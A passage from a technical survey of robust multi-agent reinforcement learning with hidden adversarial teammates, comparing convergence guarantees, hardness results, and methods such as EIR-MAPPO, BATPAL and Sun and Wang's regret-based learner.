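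Following the theory more closely might not help. A two-timescale scheme keeps the adversary near its best response throughout, so an untrained agent faces a strong adversary from the start. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found this harmful when they trained a simulated walker against an adversary that disturbed it. An unrestrained adversary kept knocking the walker over, and the walker learned little from the falls. Weakening the attacks whenever the walker was already unsteady led to higher and less variable returns, while strengthening them at those moments destabilised training. The walker was a single agent, but inexperienced defenders facing a skilled traitor could have the same trouble.

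### What holds with fewer assumptions

Other researchers have replaced the assumption of a stable equilibrium with conditions on the game itself. In 2020, Constantinos Daskalakis, Dylan Foster and Noah Golowich studied two players with opposed rewards who both observe the state. They proved that if each player follows its own policy gradient, and one learns sufficiently faster than the other, the players approach a minimax equilibrium within a finite number of episodes. This result is the closest proven counterpart to Li and colleagues' scheme, but it covers only a single defender that knows who its opponent is.

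Kalogiannis and colleagues extended the guarantee to a team facing one known adversary. Their algorithm, IPGMax, has two phases. In each round of the first phase, the adversary plays an exact best response, and then each team member independently takes one gradient step. The second phase keeps the team's policy fixed and uses a linear program to find a matching policy for the adversary.

The linear program is necessary because an arbitrary best response may not complete an equilibrium. If the defender in the door game tosses a fair coin, "always take A" is a best response for the adversary, but the defender would then want to take A every time. The defender has no reason to change only if the adversary also tosses a fair coin. Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that an adversary policy that completes the equilibrium always exists once the team has nearly stopped improving against best responses.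 A team that only wants to defend itself can skip the linear program and deploy the policy from the first phase.

Gradient steps work here because, if the other players stay fixed, a player that can no longer improve by small changes is close to a best response. This property does not hold for the team as a whole, so the members may still settle on a convention that only a joint change could improve.

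The result is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. It takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε⁴, and the bound depends on the sum of the players' action counts instead of their product. The constants are enormous, however. The algorithm sets the number of rounds to

T = 512 · S⁸ · D⁴ · (ΣAₖ + B)⁴ / ( ε⁴ · (1 − γ)¹² ),

where S is the number of states, Aₖ and B are the numbers of actions of team member k and the adversary, and D measures how far the states visited in play differ from the starting distribution. For ten states, two defenders and an adversary with two actions each, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and the most favourable D of 1, T is about 7 × 10²⁹. The formula is useful for showing how the difficulty grows, but nobody could train for that long.

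The guarantee also covers only the best round, which the team has to identify. Kalogiannis and colleagues show that checking a few randomly chosen rounds is enough to find a good one with high probability.

IPGMax requires known rewards and transition probabilities. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* gives an algorithm that instead learns from sampled play, in which each player sees only the state and its own reward. The algorithm uses a small penalty similar to the one in the door game. The adversary's return is linear in how often it visits each state and takes each action there, though not in its policy, so penalizing the squares of these frequencies gives it a unique best response to every team policy. That response changes continuously with the team's policy, but it can change sharply. If a policy change is made 100 times smaller, the resulting change in the gradient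 is only guaranteed to be 10 times smaller.

This continuity is still enough to prove convergence, with the number of rounds and samples growing polynomially with 1/ε and the size of the game. However, the adversary must nearly finish learning before each team update. The paper leaves open whether a two-timescale scheme can reach an equilibrium without this inner loop. So in 2024, the kind of training EIR-MAPPO uses had no such guarantee, even for a known adversary and fully observed states.

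#### Uncertain dynamics

Zhang and colleagues give a Q-learning algorithm for robust Markov games that converges to a robust equilibrium under certain conditions. For larger games, they derive policy gradients and an actor-critic algorithm with function approximation. They test the actor-critic algorithm in experiments but announce a convergence guarantee only for Q-learning.

Roch and Wang use two timescales for games with long-run average reward. They express a robust equilibrium as a minimum of the critic's temporal-difference error and prove that their algorithm reaches a stationary point of that error. A stationary point need not be the minimum, so the team may not reach an equilibrium. A second algorithm does reach one, but it requires extra structure and a way to solve a one-shot game at every step.

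Gai and Shi prove a finite-sample guarantee for a coarse correlated equilibrium, the weaker notion in which agents may follow shared recommendations. Their algorithm assumes a simulator and values that are linear in d features. For episodes of H steps, it needs on the order of H⁹d³/ε⁴ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, so doubling the episode length multiplies this bound by 512.

#### Making the equilibrium unique

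Another approach changes the players' objectives so that a stable equilibrium exists. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) assumes that players dislike risk and do not always pick the best action. If these tendencies are strong enough, the one-step game in each state becomes strongly monotone, which rules out a second equilibrium. This condition depends only on the players' risk aversion and imperfect rationality, so it can hold whatever the original game's rewards are. The paper then proves that an actor-critic algorithm, in which the actor unusually learns faster than the critic, finds this equilibrium from a finite number of samples.

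In a matching game, a guarantee of this kind would keep the team from learning to coordinate. Any condition that leaves one equilibrium and treats the two doors alike must select coin tosses. In a common model of imperfect choice, for example, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/τ)), where Δ is the advantage of A over B and a larger τ means more random choices. For two loyal robots, the two conventions disappear once τ reaches 0.5, and the robots then toss coins and match half of the time. With a smaller τ, the conventions remain, but the equilibrium is no longer unique.

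#### Hidden adversaries during training

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves convergence for a different kind of attack, in which hidden faulty agents can corrupt the estimates of values and rewards that agents share with their neighbours. Agents learn by combining these estimates. Earlier methods removed only some of the resulting bias, so they guaranteed only that the policies would end up near a solution. The new method, FRAC-MARL, removes the bias before the agents combine their estimates. The agents' critics therefore converge to the values they would have reached without faulty agents, and the policies converge almost surely to a stable equilibrium of the actor's differential equation.

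This conclusion allows different starting points to lead to different equilibria, and the paper describes it as the standard guarantee for actor-critic methods even with a single agent. A similar statement would suit EIR-MAPPO better than A.5 does because it allows several conventions, though it would not specify which one the team ends up with.

Sun and Wang study hidden agents that corrupt actions, which is closer to the problem of the compromised marine. They measure success by low regret, which limits the damage during learning, but the controller's policy may not converge.

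#### Best, average or last policy

Anyone deploying a team needs to know whether a guarantee covers the best, average or last policy. In the unpenalised door game, the swinging policies average to a fair coin, even though neither robot is tossing a fair coin at most moments. Probabilities are easy to average, but averaging the weights of two neural networks does not generally average their behaviour, so designers would prefer last-iterate convergence, in which the policies themselves approach an equilibrium. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies it for players with opposed rewards who learn only from the outcomes of their own actions. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) studies it for networks of players whose rewards split into separate interactions between neighbours. A shared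 reward often cannot be split in this way. For example, if the three-penny game had a fourth player and the team scored only when all four pennies matched, no sum of payoffs between pairs would give the same reward.

| Result | Setting | Adversary in the team | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Partial observation, hidden types | Hidden | Almost sure convergence if a globally stable equilibrium exists; no rate |
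| Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich | Two players, observed states | Known opponent | Minimax equilibrium in a finite number of episodes |
| Kalogiannis and colleagues | Observed states, known model | Known | Best round is ε-approximate after O(1/ε⁴) rounds |
| *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* | Observed states, sampled play | Known | Best round is ε-approximate on average; polynomial rounds and samples |
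| Zhang and colleagues | Uncertain rewards and transitions | None | Q-learning converges under certain conditions |
| Roch and Wang | Uncertain transitions, average reward | None | Stationary point of the critic's error |
| Gai and Shi | Uncertain transitions, linear features | None | Coarse correlated equilibrium from about H⁹d³/ε⁴ samples |
| *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* | Arbitrary rewards, risk-averse players | None | Risk-averse equilibrium from finitely many samples |
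| *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | Agents that combine estimates while learning | Hidden | Almost sure convergence to a stable equilibrium |

### Which hardness results apply?

A theorem that guaranteed fast convergence with hidden types and partial observation would conflict with known limits of computation. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best joint policy of a Dec-POMDP with a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and they provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The difficulty comes from the agents' histories of observations. With two possible observations per step, an agent can have over a million histories after 20 steps, and the best action after each one depends on what the partner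 would do after every history it might have seen.

This result applies directly to the search for the best team policy, because a Dec-POMDP is a BARDec-POMDP in which no agent is ever compromised. It does not automatically apply to Li and colleagues' equilibrium, which requires only that each agent be individually optimal. But that equilibrium is also hard to find. A team of one agent with no adversary faces an ordinary POMDP, and Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that solving one over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Researchers widely believe that such problems have no efficient algorithm. Computing a worst-case adversary against fixed defenders is hard for the same reason.

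Conflicting rewards are a separate source of difficulty. A one-shot game with two players and arbitrary rewards always has a Nash equilibrium, but finding one is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve PPAD-complete problems. Kalogiannis and colleagues cite similar hardness results for stationary coarse correlated equilibria, even in games where two players take turns. They also cite a theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that no learning rule in a broad class reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Gai and Shi add that the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium of a general Markov game can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

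These results limit what can be proved about players with arbitrary rewards, including those in general robust Markov games. They do not rule out efficient learning for a team that shares one reward and faces a single opponent with the opposite reward, and Kalogiannis and colleagues' algorithm shows that an approximate equilibrium of such a game can be found efficiently. The BARDec-POMDP has the same reward structure if a single extra player controls whichever agent is compromised, but its defenders see neither the types nor the whole state. A proof for hidden adversaries would therefore need some restriction on what the agents observe or remember to keep the problem tractable.

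Even when everyone knows the adversary and sees the state, it is also hard to compute an equilibrium precisely or to find the best one. With a bound of 1/ε⁴, each extra decimal digit of accuracy takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Kalogiannis and colleagues consider it unlikely that any algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the number of digits, because such an algorithm would also efficiently solve every problem in a class called CLS. Finding the team-maxmin equilibrium, the best one for the defenders, is already intractable with two defenders and one adversary. Designers can train several teams from different starting points and keep the one that holds up best under attack, but they cannot tell from this how much better another convention would have been.

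## What if the prior or the adversary's aim is misjudged?

EIR-MAPPO trains its defenders with teammates that are either loyal or as harmful as possible, so they can misjudge a teammate that is merely faulty. Suppose robot 2 in the crate game has a worn gripper and drops one crate in five. Lifting with it still earns 8 points on average, twice what the small box earns. But robot 1 has trained only with loyal partners, which never drop a crate, and worst-case adversaries, which always do. After the first drop, it concludes that robot 2 is an adversary and takes the small box from then on. It loses an average of 4 points per crate and never sees the successful lifts that would correct its mistake.

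Kazari and Dán raise three objections to training against a single worst-case adversary. First, an attacker may have some goal other than the team's defeat, and a fault has no goal at all, so the best policy for the worst case can be far from the best one for the actual case. Second, gradient training may not find the worst case. It can stop at an attack that no small change would make more harmful, even though a very different attack would do more damage. Third, defenders that meet only slight variations of one adversary may learn to counter that adversary's habits. Against a different adversary, they may get less than the payoff that a max-min policy is supposed to guarantee.

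The first objection is mainly about lost opportunities, since a true max-min policy keeps its guarantee whatever the adversary wants, and Robot 1 still gets its 4 points. The other two objections are about safety, because they give reasons the guarantee may fail.

### A scale for adversaries

Kazari and Dán let an agent's type be any number from 0 to 1. An agent of type 0 maximises the team's reward, and one of type 1 minimises it. Each number in between stands for some other reward function the agent might be maximising. They judge a policy by its Bayesian regret. To calculate it, they take the best return any policy could earn with an agent of each type, subtract what the policy being judged earns, and average these differences over the prior. In the one-shot crate game with a 0.3 chance of an adversary, lifting loses nothing with a loyal partner and 4 points with an adversary, so its Bayesian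 regret is 1.2.

No training run can cover a continuum of reward functions, and the defenders never see the adversary's reward function anyway. They see only its effects. Kazari and Dán therefore rank adversaries by the harm they would do to a reference team, which has trained without any adversary. Let Vmax be the reference team's return when everyone is loyal, and Vmin the lowest return that a given compromised agent can force on it. An adversary that lowers the reference team's return to V has the severity

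η = (Vmax − V) / (Vmax − Vmin).

For 2s3z, a StarCraft scenario with a team of five, Vmax is set to 15.3 and Vmin to 4. An adversary that lowers the return to 9 therefore has a severity of (15.3 − 9)/(15.3 − 4), or about 0.56.

They then divide the scale into K equal bands. With K = 4, this adversary falls in band 3, which covers severities above 0.5 and up to 0.75, or returns between about 6.8 and 9.65. If the states are observable, every band contains at least one policy, because the compromised agent can follow its most harmful policy with probability α at each step and its loyal policy otherwise. As α rises from 0 to 1, the return falls continuously from 15.3 to 4 and passes through every band.

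The representative of a band is the policy in it that most harms the current defenders. The defenders train against all the representatives and hold a belief about which agent is compromised and how severe the attack is. With five agents and four bands there are 21 cases, including one with no adversary. Kazari and Dán call the algorithm BATPAL, short for Bayesian Type-Partitioned Adversarial Learning.

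Severity is a coarse description of behaviour. A marine that hangs back and one that leads its companions into an ambush may cost the reference team equally many points, which puts them in the same band. Representatives of different bands must differ to some extent. Kazari and Dán prove that, for rewards between −1 and 1, the average KL divergence between pairs of representatives is at least

(1 − γ)² · (Vmax − Vmin)² · (K − 2) / (12K).

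With γ = 0.9, a difference of 5 between Vmax and Vmin, and four bands, the bound is only about 0.01. At that rate, a defender would need almost 400 steps to raise its belief in the right band from 0.25 to 0.95. With two bands, the bound is zero because both representatives could lie next to the boundary between the bands.

### A bound that the undefended team also meets

Kazari and Dán give a regret bound for games with observable states. Suppose the defenders know which agent is compromised and which band k its policy belongs to, and they use the best policy for the worst adversary in that band. Against any adversary in the band, their regret is then at most

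k · (Vmax − Vmin) / K.

In 2s3z with four bands, the limits are about 2.8, 5.7, 8.5 and 11.3 points. With a single band, the limit is 11.3 for every adversary, however mild. Kazari and Dán conclude that the division into bands keeps a team from responding badly to mild attacks.

The proof uses two facts. No policy can earn more than Vmax, and by the definition of band k, the reference policy earns at least Vmax − k(Vmax − Vmin)/K against every adversary in that band. The best policy for the band must do at least as well in its own worst case. The same two facts bound the regret of the reference policy, so a team that uses it, with no defence, meets the bound in every band without knowing which band it faces. In the top band, the bound is the full 11.3 points between Vmin and Vmax for any K.

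The bound therefore cannot show that BATPAL improves on an undefended team. It also applies only to a policy fitted to one known agent and band, whereas the deployed policy has to infer both from its observations. Evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

### Keeping an adversary in its band

To train the representative of band 3, the algorithm needs a policy that does as much harm as possible to the current defenders, while keeping the reference team's return between l = 6.8 and h = 9.65. The objective and the constraint involve different teams, so the adversary has to play two sets of episodes, one with each team. Kazari and Dán call this externally constrained reinforcement learning. They replace the constraint with a penalty, so that the adversary minimises

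V₁ − λ log(V₀ − l) − λ log(h − V₀),

where V₁ is the current defenders' return, V₀ is the reference team's return and λ is a small weight. The penalty grows without limit as V₀ approaches either edge of the band, which keeps the adversary inside.

They prove that gradient steps on this objective converge under four conditions:

1. The estimates of V₀ and of the gradients of both returns are unbiased.
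2. The log-probabilities of the adversary's actions have bounded first and second derivatives with respect to its parameters.
3. Training starts strictly inside the band.
4. The gradient of V₀ is never zero near an edge, so that a small step can always move the policy away from it.

For any ε and δ, some choice of step sizes, number of updates and number of episodes per update then ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, training visits a policy whose gradient is no larger than ε. As λ shrinks to zero, this policy approaches a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. That point can still be a local optimum rather than the worst policy in the band. The theorem also assumes that the defenders stay fixed while the adversary learns.

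The theorem's step sizes depend on quantities that are hard to estimate, and noise can push a policy out of its band when it is near the edge. BATPAL therefore uses PPO updates, which limit each change to the policy, and steers the adversary back whenever it leaves the band, though the theorem does not cover this version.

It also doesn't cover training both sides together. Kazari and Dán do this, reasoning that an adversary stays near its best response if it learns at least as fast as the defenders. They give both sides the same learning rate, but each round updates the defenders and at most one of the K adversaries, so each adversary learns less often than the defenders. In EIR-MAPPO, the adversary learns five or ten times as often as the defenders.

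### Testing EIR-MAPPO again

Kazari and Dán compared BATPAL with EIR-MAPPO and other methods in four main environments: the StarCraft scenarios 2s3z and MMM, the latter with ten team members, a five-agent version of Level-Based Foraging, and the three-agent game Spread. Each team faced ten attacks, each on one member at a time. Four were the representatives from BATPAL's training, and three came from the training of EIR-MAPPO and two other robust methods, Gen-Maxmin and RAP. The last three were new to every method. One only minimised the team's reward, and the other two also earned a bonus for behaving normally.

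For each attack, Kazari and Dán also trained a defender against that attack alone and told it what it was facing. Its results give a rough idea of what is achievable. The table shows win rates in 2s3z.

| Attack | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Plain MAPPO | Defender trained for this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Band 1 (mildest) | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Band 2 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
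| Band 3 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Band 4 (most severe) | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| EIR-MAPPO's own adversary | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| New, minimises reward | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| New, some stealth | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| New, more stealth | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

BATPAL won 72% of its games against the new reward-minimising attacker, almost as many as the defender trained for that attack, while EIR-MAPPO won 35%. A misjudged aim cannot explain this difference, because EIR-MAPPO was trained against an attacker with the same aim. The result fits the second and third objections better. EIR-MAPPO won 20% of its games against its own adversary but only 7% against the representative of band 4, so its training had not produced the most harmful attack.

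Other results also support the first objection. Against the mildest adversary in 2s3z, EIR-MAPPO won less often than plain MAPPO, which has no defence. In Spread, it scored below plain MAPPO against eight of the ten attacks. In foraging, when no agent was compromised, its reward was about 0.60, compared with 0.73 for plain MAPPO. Li and colleagues had found little or no such drop in reward in their own foraging game, which had four agents and a larger grid.

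BATPAL did better than EIR-MAPPO in 38 of the 40 combinations of attack and environment, including all 12 with new attackers. Both exceptions were in Spread, where scores of 0 and 1 stand for rewards of −189 and −47. EIR-MAPPO scored 0.67 to BATPAL's 0.64 against EIR-MAPPO's own adversary, and 0.65 to 0.61 against RAP's. These differences are small, but the gap was larger in 11m, one of two additional StarCraft scenarios, where EIR-MAPPO won 51% of its games against its own adversary and BATPAL won 29% against the same one. Training against one particular attacker can evidently still help if that attacker appears.

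Kazari and Dán report that BATPAL achieves almost no regret in many cases. In 2s3z, this holds for the most severe attacks (band 4), where BATPAL's win rate was 0.03 below that of the specially trained defender. It does not hold for mild attacks, where the gap was 0.30 in band 1 and 0.39 in band 2. Mild attacks may leave too little evidence for the defenders to choose the right response in time.

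The number of bands also matters more than one would expect from the theory. Against the new reward-minimising attacker in 2s3z, BATPAL won 16% of its games with three bands, 72% with four and 79% with five. With three bands, it would have done worse than EIR-MAPPO. The same change made much less difference in the other environments. A designer has to find the right number by testing, because the regret bound doesn't give it, and each extra band adds another adversary network to train.

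The tests were also easier in one respect than those of Li and colleagues, who trained a new attacker against each frozen team. Kazari and Dán appear to have used the same attackers for all methods, since they report a single specially trained defender for each attack. An attacker trained against BATPAL's final policy might do more damage.

BATPAL can also prepare a team for several compromised agents by treating them as one large agent with a single severity, although a team of ten has 120 possible groups of three. Kazari and Dán used BATPAL to train the MMM team for three compromised members. The team won 32% of its games when the reward-minimising attacker controlled two members, compared with 24% for RAP and 6% for Gen-Maxmin. No method won any games when the attacker controlled three.

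In the later study of 82,620 experiments, Li and colleagues found that teams that cooperated better also withstood mild disturbances better, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew more severe. A team's performance in ordinary play is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a severe attack.

### Why did the true type not help?

To find out what the belief contributes, Kazari and Dán trained one variant of BATPAL with no belief and another that received the adversary's true type instead of an estimate. Against the new reward-minimising attacker in 2s3z, the version with a learned belief won 72% of its games, the one without a belief 33%, and the one with the true type 34%. It seems odd that knowing the true type barely improved on having no belief.

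Their explanation is that a type records only the severity of an attack, not how the attacker behaves. Suppose marine 2 is labelled as compromised and in band 4. In training, this label always meant the representative of band 4, so the defenders learned to counter that policy. A new attacker with the same label may behave differently, and the label then makes the defenders confident in the wrong response. A learned belief instead depends on what the attacker does. If a severe new attack resembles the representative of band 2, the belief can shift towards band 2 and lead the defenders to a more suitable response.

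Lost memory may explain part of the result, as in the tests of EIR-MAPPO, because both variants also lack the recurrent belief network's summary of past behaviour. A version with the true type and a separate memory would show how much of the drop comes from the type label itself. In Spread, however, the true type raised the score against one of the stealthier attackers from 0.67 to 0.78.

Another variant trained against four fixed attackers with different balances of harm and stealth. In 2s3z, it won 14% of its games against the less stealthy of the two new attackers, compared with 52% for BATPAL. Training against varied attackers is therefore not enough. One likely reason is that fixed attackers stop being a challenge once the defenders have learned to counter them, while BATPAL's adversaries keep adapting.

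### The cost of a wrong prior

BATPAL allows for more kinds of adversary than EIR-MAPPO, but it still needs a prior, and Kazari and Dán used a uniform one. They count K + 1 types when they estimate the resources needed for training, which suggests that about a fifth of BATPAL's training episodes had no adversary, compared with half of EIR-MAPPO's. Without an attack, both teams won at least 96% of their 2s3z games, so this difference did little harm there.

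In the original door game, overestimating the probability of an adversary can lower the defender's payoff by a different amount than underestimating it. Suppose the designer puts the probability at 0.25 when it is really 0.6. The defender always takes door A and earns 0.4, although tossing a coin would earn 0.5. If the designer assumes 0.6 and the truth is 0.25, the defender tosses a coin and earns 0.5, although always taking A would earn 0.75. In this example, the defender loses 0.25 from too much suspicion, compared with 0.1 from too much trust.

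A team that computes the exact best policy for its assumed prior loses at most 2 · TV · H · B in expected return if that prior is wrong. Here TV is the total variation distance between the assumed and true priors, H is the number of steps in an episode, and B is the length of the interval that contains each step's reward. Switching from one prior to the other changes the expected return of any fixed policy by at most TV · H · B, so the team can misjudge the difference between two policies by at most twice that amount. The bound still holds when the adversary plays its best response, because that response depends on the defenders' policy and not on the prior they used to choose it.

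Approximate methods can be more sensitive to a wrong prior. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) study Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one possible environment from its current belief at each step and acts as if it were the real one. They prove that a wrong prior reduces expected total reward by at most 2 · H² · TV · B, where H is the number of steps, TV is the total variation distance between the wrong and correct priors, and B bounds the range of average rewards. The bound grows with the square of H because a wrong belief can change the agent's actions at every step, and therefore everything it observes afterwards. They also show that, in the worst case, this bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

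No agent can lose more than H · B in an episode, so this bound is informative only when TV is below 1/(2H). For a 25-step episode, the TV between the assumed prior and the truth must be below 0.02. It can be much larger when an attacker always picks the same robot. If Li and colleagues' prior gives each of three robots a one in six chance of being the adversary, and the attacker always picks robot 2, TV is 5/6.

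Over a long interaction, evidence eventually outweighs a wrong prior if the prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the real case a positive probability. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this helps little when an interaction lasts only a few steps.

A prior can keep affecting a player's payoffs long after that player has identified the other player's type. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, tested the planning method HBA in 78 repeated games with two players and two actions. HBA had ten candidate types, always including the correct one, which it often identified within three to five rounds. The choice of prior still affected its later payoffs because different priors led to different opening moves, the other player adapted to those moves, and the game took a different course. Planning further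 ahead sometimes reduced this effect and sometimes increased it.

Albrecht and colleagues also computed priors automatically. One of their methods finds the prior that minimises the largest expected loss from planning against the wrong type. In the door game, planning for a loyal partner when the partner is an adversary loses 0.5, and so does the opposite mistake, so the method gives each type a probability of 1/2. This kind of prior suits games with a deliberate attacker because it depends on how much each mistake loses, not on how often attacks happen, which may be unknown.

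No choice of prior helps if the list of types leaves out the teammate's real behaviour. In their longer study of hypothesised behaviours, Albrecht and colleagues give an agent a statistical test that checks during play whether a teammate's actions are plausible for the type the agent assumes. In the crate game, robot 1 could use such a test to detect that a partner that drops one crate in five is neither loyal nor a worst-case adversary, if robot 1 keeps lifting long enough to tell.

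### Learning without a prior

Sun and Wang use no prior. In their model, the Byzantine team Markov decision process (MDP), the compromised agents see the central controller's plan before they replace their own actions, and the same agents stay compromised for K episodes of H steps each. The controller sees the states, the rewards and its own plans, but not the actions the agents carry out.

The security value W(π) of a policy π is its expected return against the most harmful replacements, and v* is the highest security value that any policy can achieve. If the controller uses policy πₖ in episode k, its security regret is

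Σ ( v* − W(πₖ) ), summed over all K episodes.

This counts what the compromised agents could have done to each policy, even if they did nothing. Let mₖ be the expected return against the replacements that the attacker really used. Security regret then splits into two parts:

Σ ( v* − W(πₖ) ) = Σ ( v* − mₖ ) + Σ ( mₖ − W(πₖ) ).

The first part is the return regret, which compares v* with what the team earned. The second is the response gap, which measures how far the attacker held back.

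Suppose a controller directs both robots in the crate game and robot 2 is compromised. The best guaranteed return, v*, is 4, which the team can secure by taking the box. The controller instead plans for both robots to lift, which guarantees 0, but robot 2 cooperates for now and the team earns 10. The security regret for this episode is 4, the sum of a return regret of −6 and a response gap of 10. The return regret is negative because the team earned more than v*, even though robot 2 could have reduced its return to 0.

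### What a dormant attacker conceals

Sun and Wang prove that a controller cannot always learn to close this gap. Their example can be restated with two robots hoisting a crate. Robot 1 chooses the left or the right rope, and robot 2, which is compromised, either supports the crate or lets go. One rope is strong enough to hold the crate alone, and the other holds it only with robot 2's support. The team earns 1 if the crate stays up. Either rope could be the strong one, so there are two possible worlds.

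If robot 2 always supports the crate, the team earns 1 in every episode in both worlds, so its return regret is zero and the controller cannot learn which rope is strong. If the controller chooses the left rope with probability 0.7, its policy has a security value of 0.7 in one world and 0.3 in the other, while the best possible value is 1 in both. The shortfalls are 0.3 and 0.7, and they add up to 1 for any probability it chooses. After 1,000 episodes, the security regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to 1,000, so the regret is at least 500 in one of them.

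Knowing that robot 2 is compromised would not help the controller, because it would still lack a fact about the ropes that the attacker is concealing. This differs from the case where an adversary hides its identity by imitating a loyal teammate. The controller also cannot run the experiment that would reveal the fact, because only robot 2 can let go.

An attacker that always does its worst gives the controller much more to learn from. The response gap is then zero, and security regret equals return regret. Sun and Wang give a learning algorithm whose expected security regret is at most

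Õ( H² · S · √(A·K) ) + the expected response gap,

where S is the number of states, A is the number of joint actions and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Apart from the gap, the total regret only doubles when the number of episodes quadruples, so the average regret per episode halves.

The algorithm keeps a set of models that give lower limits on what a planned action achieves and discards those that fit the observed outcomes poorly. It then chooses its next policy at random from a distribution that balances earning reward against testing the remaining models. It does this without identifying the compromised agents or reconstructing their actions. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy developed the general method. Sun and Wang changed it to check the predictions once per time step instead of once for every state, which reduces the bound by a factor of √S, or tenfold for 100 states.

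The result depends on a planning oracle, a procedure that finds an almost optimal distribution over policies in every episode. Sun and Wang do not show that this can be done efficiently. The hidden constants are also large. For ten steps, ten states and two agents with two actions each, the full bound improves on the trivial limit of H · K only after about 84 billion episodes. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size, which weakens the bound further. The bound is more useful for showing which quantities make learning hard than for predicting how long a real team would take.

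### Does the attacker see the plan?

All these learning results assume an attacker that sees the planned action before it responds. Its choices form a rectangular uncertainty set like those in robust Markov games. In the ramp example, such a set exaggerated the threat because it let the traitor change from robot to robot. Sun and Wang instead build their set from the replacements available to the one real group, so it describes the threat exactly, although the controller does not know what the set contains.

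An attacker that cannot see the plan must choose one response for all the plans the controller might have made in that state, so the controller may need to randomise. Sun and Wang prove that the controller can still restrict itself to policies that depend only on the time step and the state, but they give no regret bound for this case.

A wrong assumption about what the attacker sees can reduce the team's reward as much as a wrong prior. Suppose robot 1 in the door game knows its partner is an adversary and has a third option, a small job that earns 0.3 whatever robot 2 does. If robot 2 sees which door robot 1 chooses before it moves, it can always pick the other one, so the job is best. If robot 2 can't see the choice, robot 1 does better by tossing a coin to choose a door, which earns 0.5 on average. A team that wrongly assumes the attacker sees the choice takes the job and gives up 0.2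 on average. A team that wrongly assumes the attacker can't see it tosses the coin and earns nothing, when the job would have earned 0.3.

### What each approach needs to know

| | EIR-MAPPO | BATPAL | Sun and Wang's learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be compromised | Prior over agents | Prior over agents and severity bands | Unknown group, the same in every episode |
| Assumed aim | Minimise the team's reward | Any, represented by the worst policy in each band | Any, but the response gap is added to the bound |
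| What training or learning requires | Simulator that reveals the true types | The same, plus a reference team and estimates of Vmax and Vmin | Central controller, observed states and a planning oracle |
| When it learns | Before deployment | Before deployment | While the attack is going on |
| Main guarantee | Convergence if a globally stable equilibrium exists | Regret bound for one known agent and band; convergence of each adversary against fixed defenders | Bound on security regret over K episodes |

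Sun and Wang's learner needs no prior, but it has to make its mistakes in real operation. That could suit a warehouse where the same robots repeat the same short task many thousands of times and a failed attempt does little harm. A squad of marines that fights one battle has no earlier episodes to learn from, so it needs a policy trained in advance. Whoever trains that policy has to decide how often each kind of traitor appears in the simulator.
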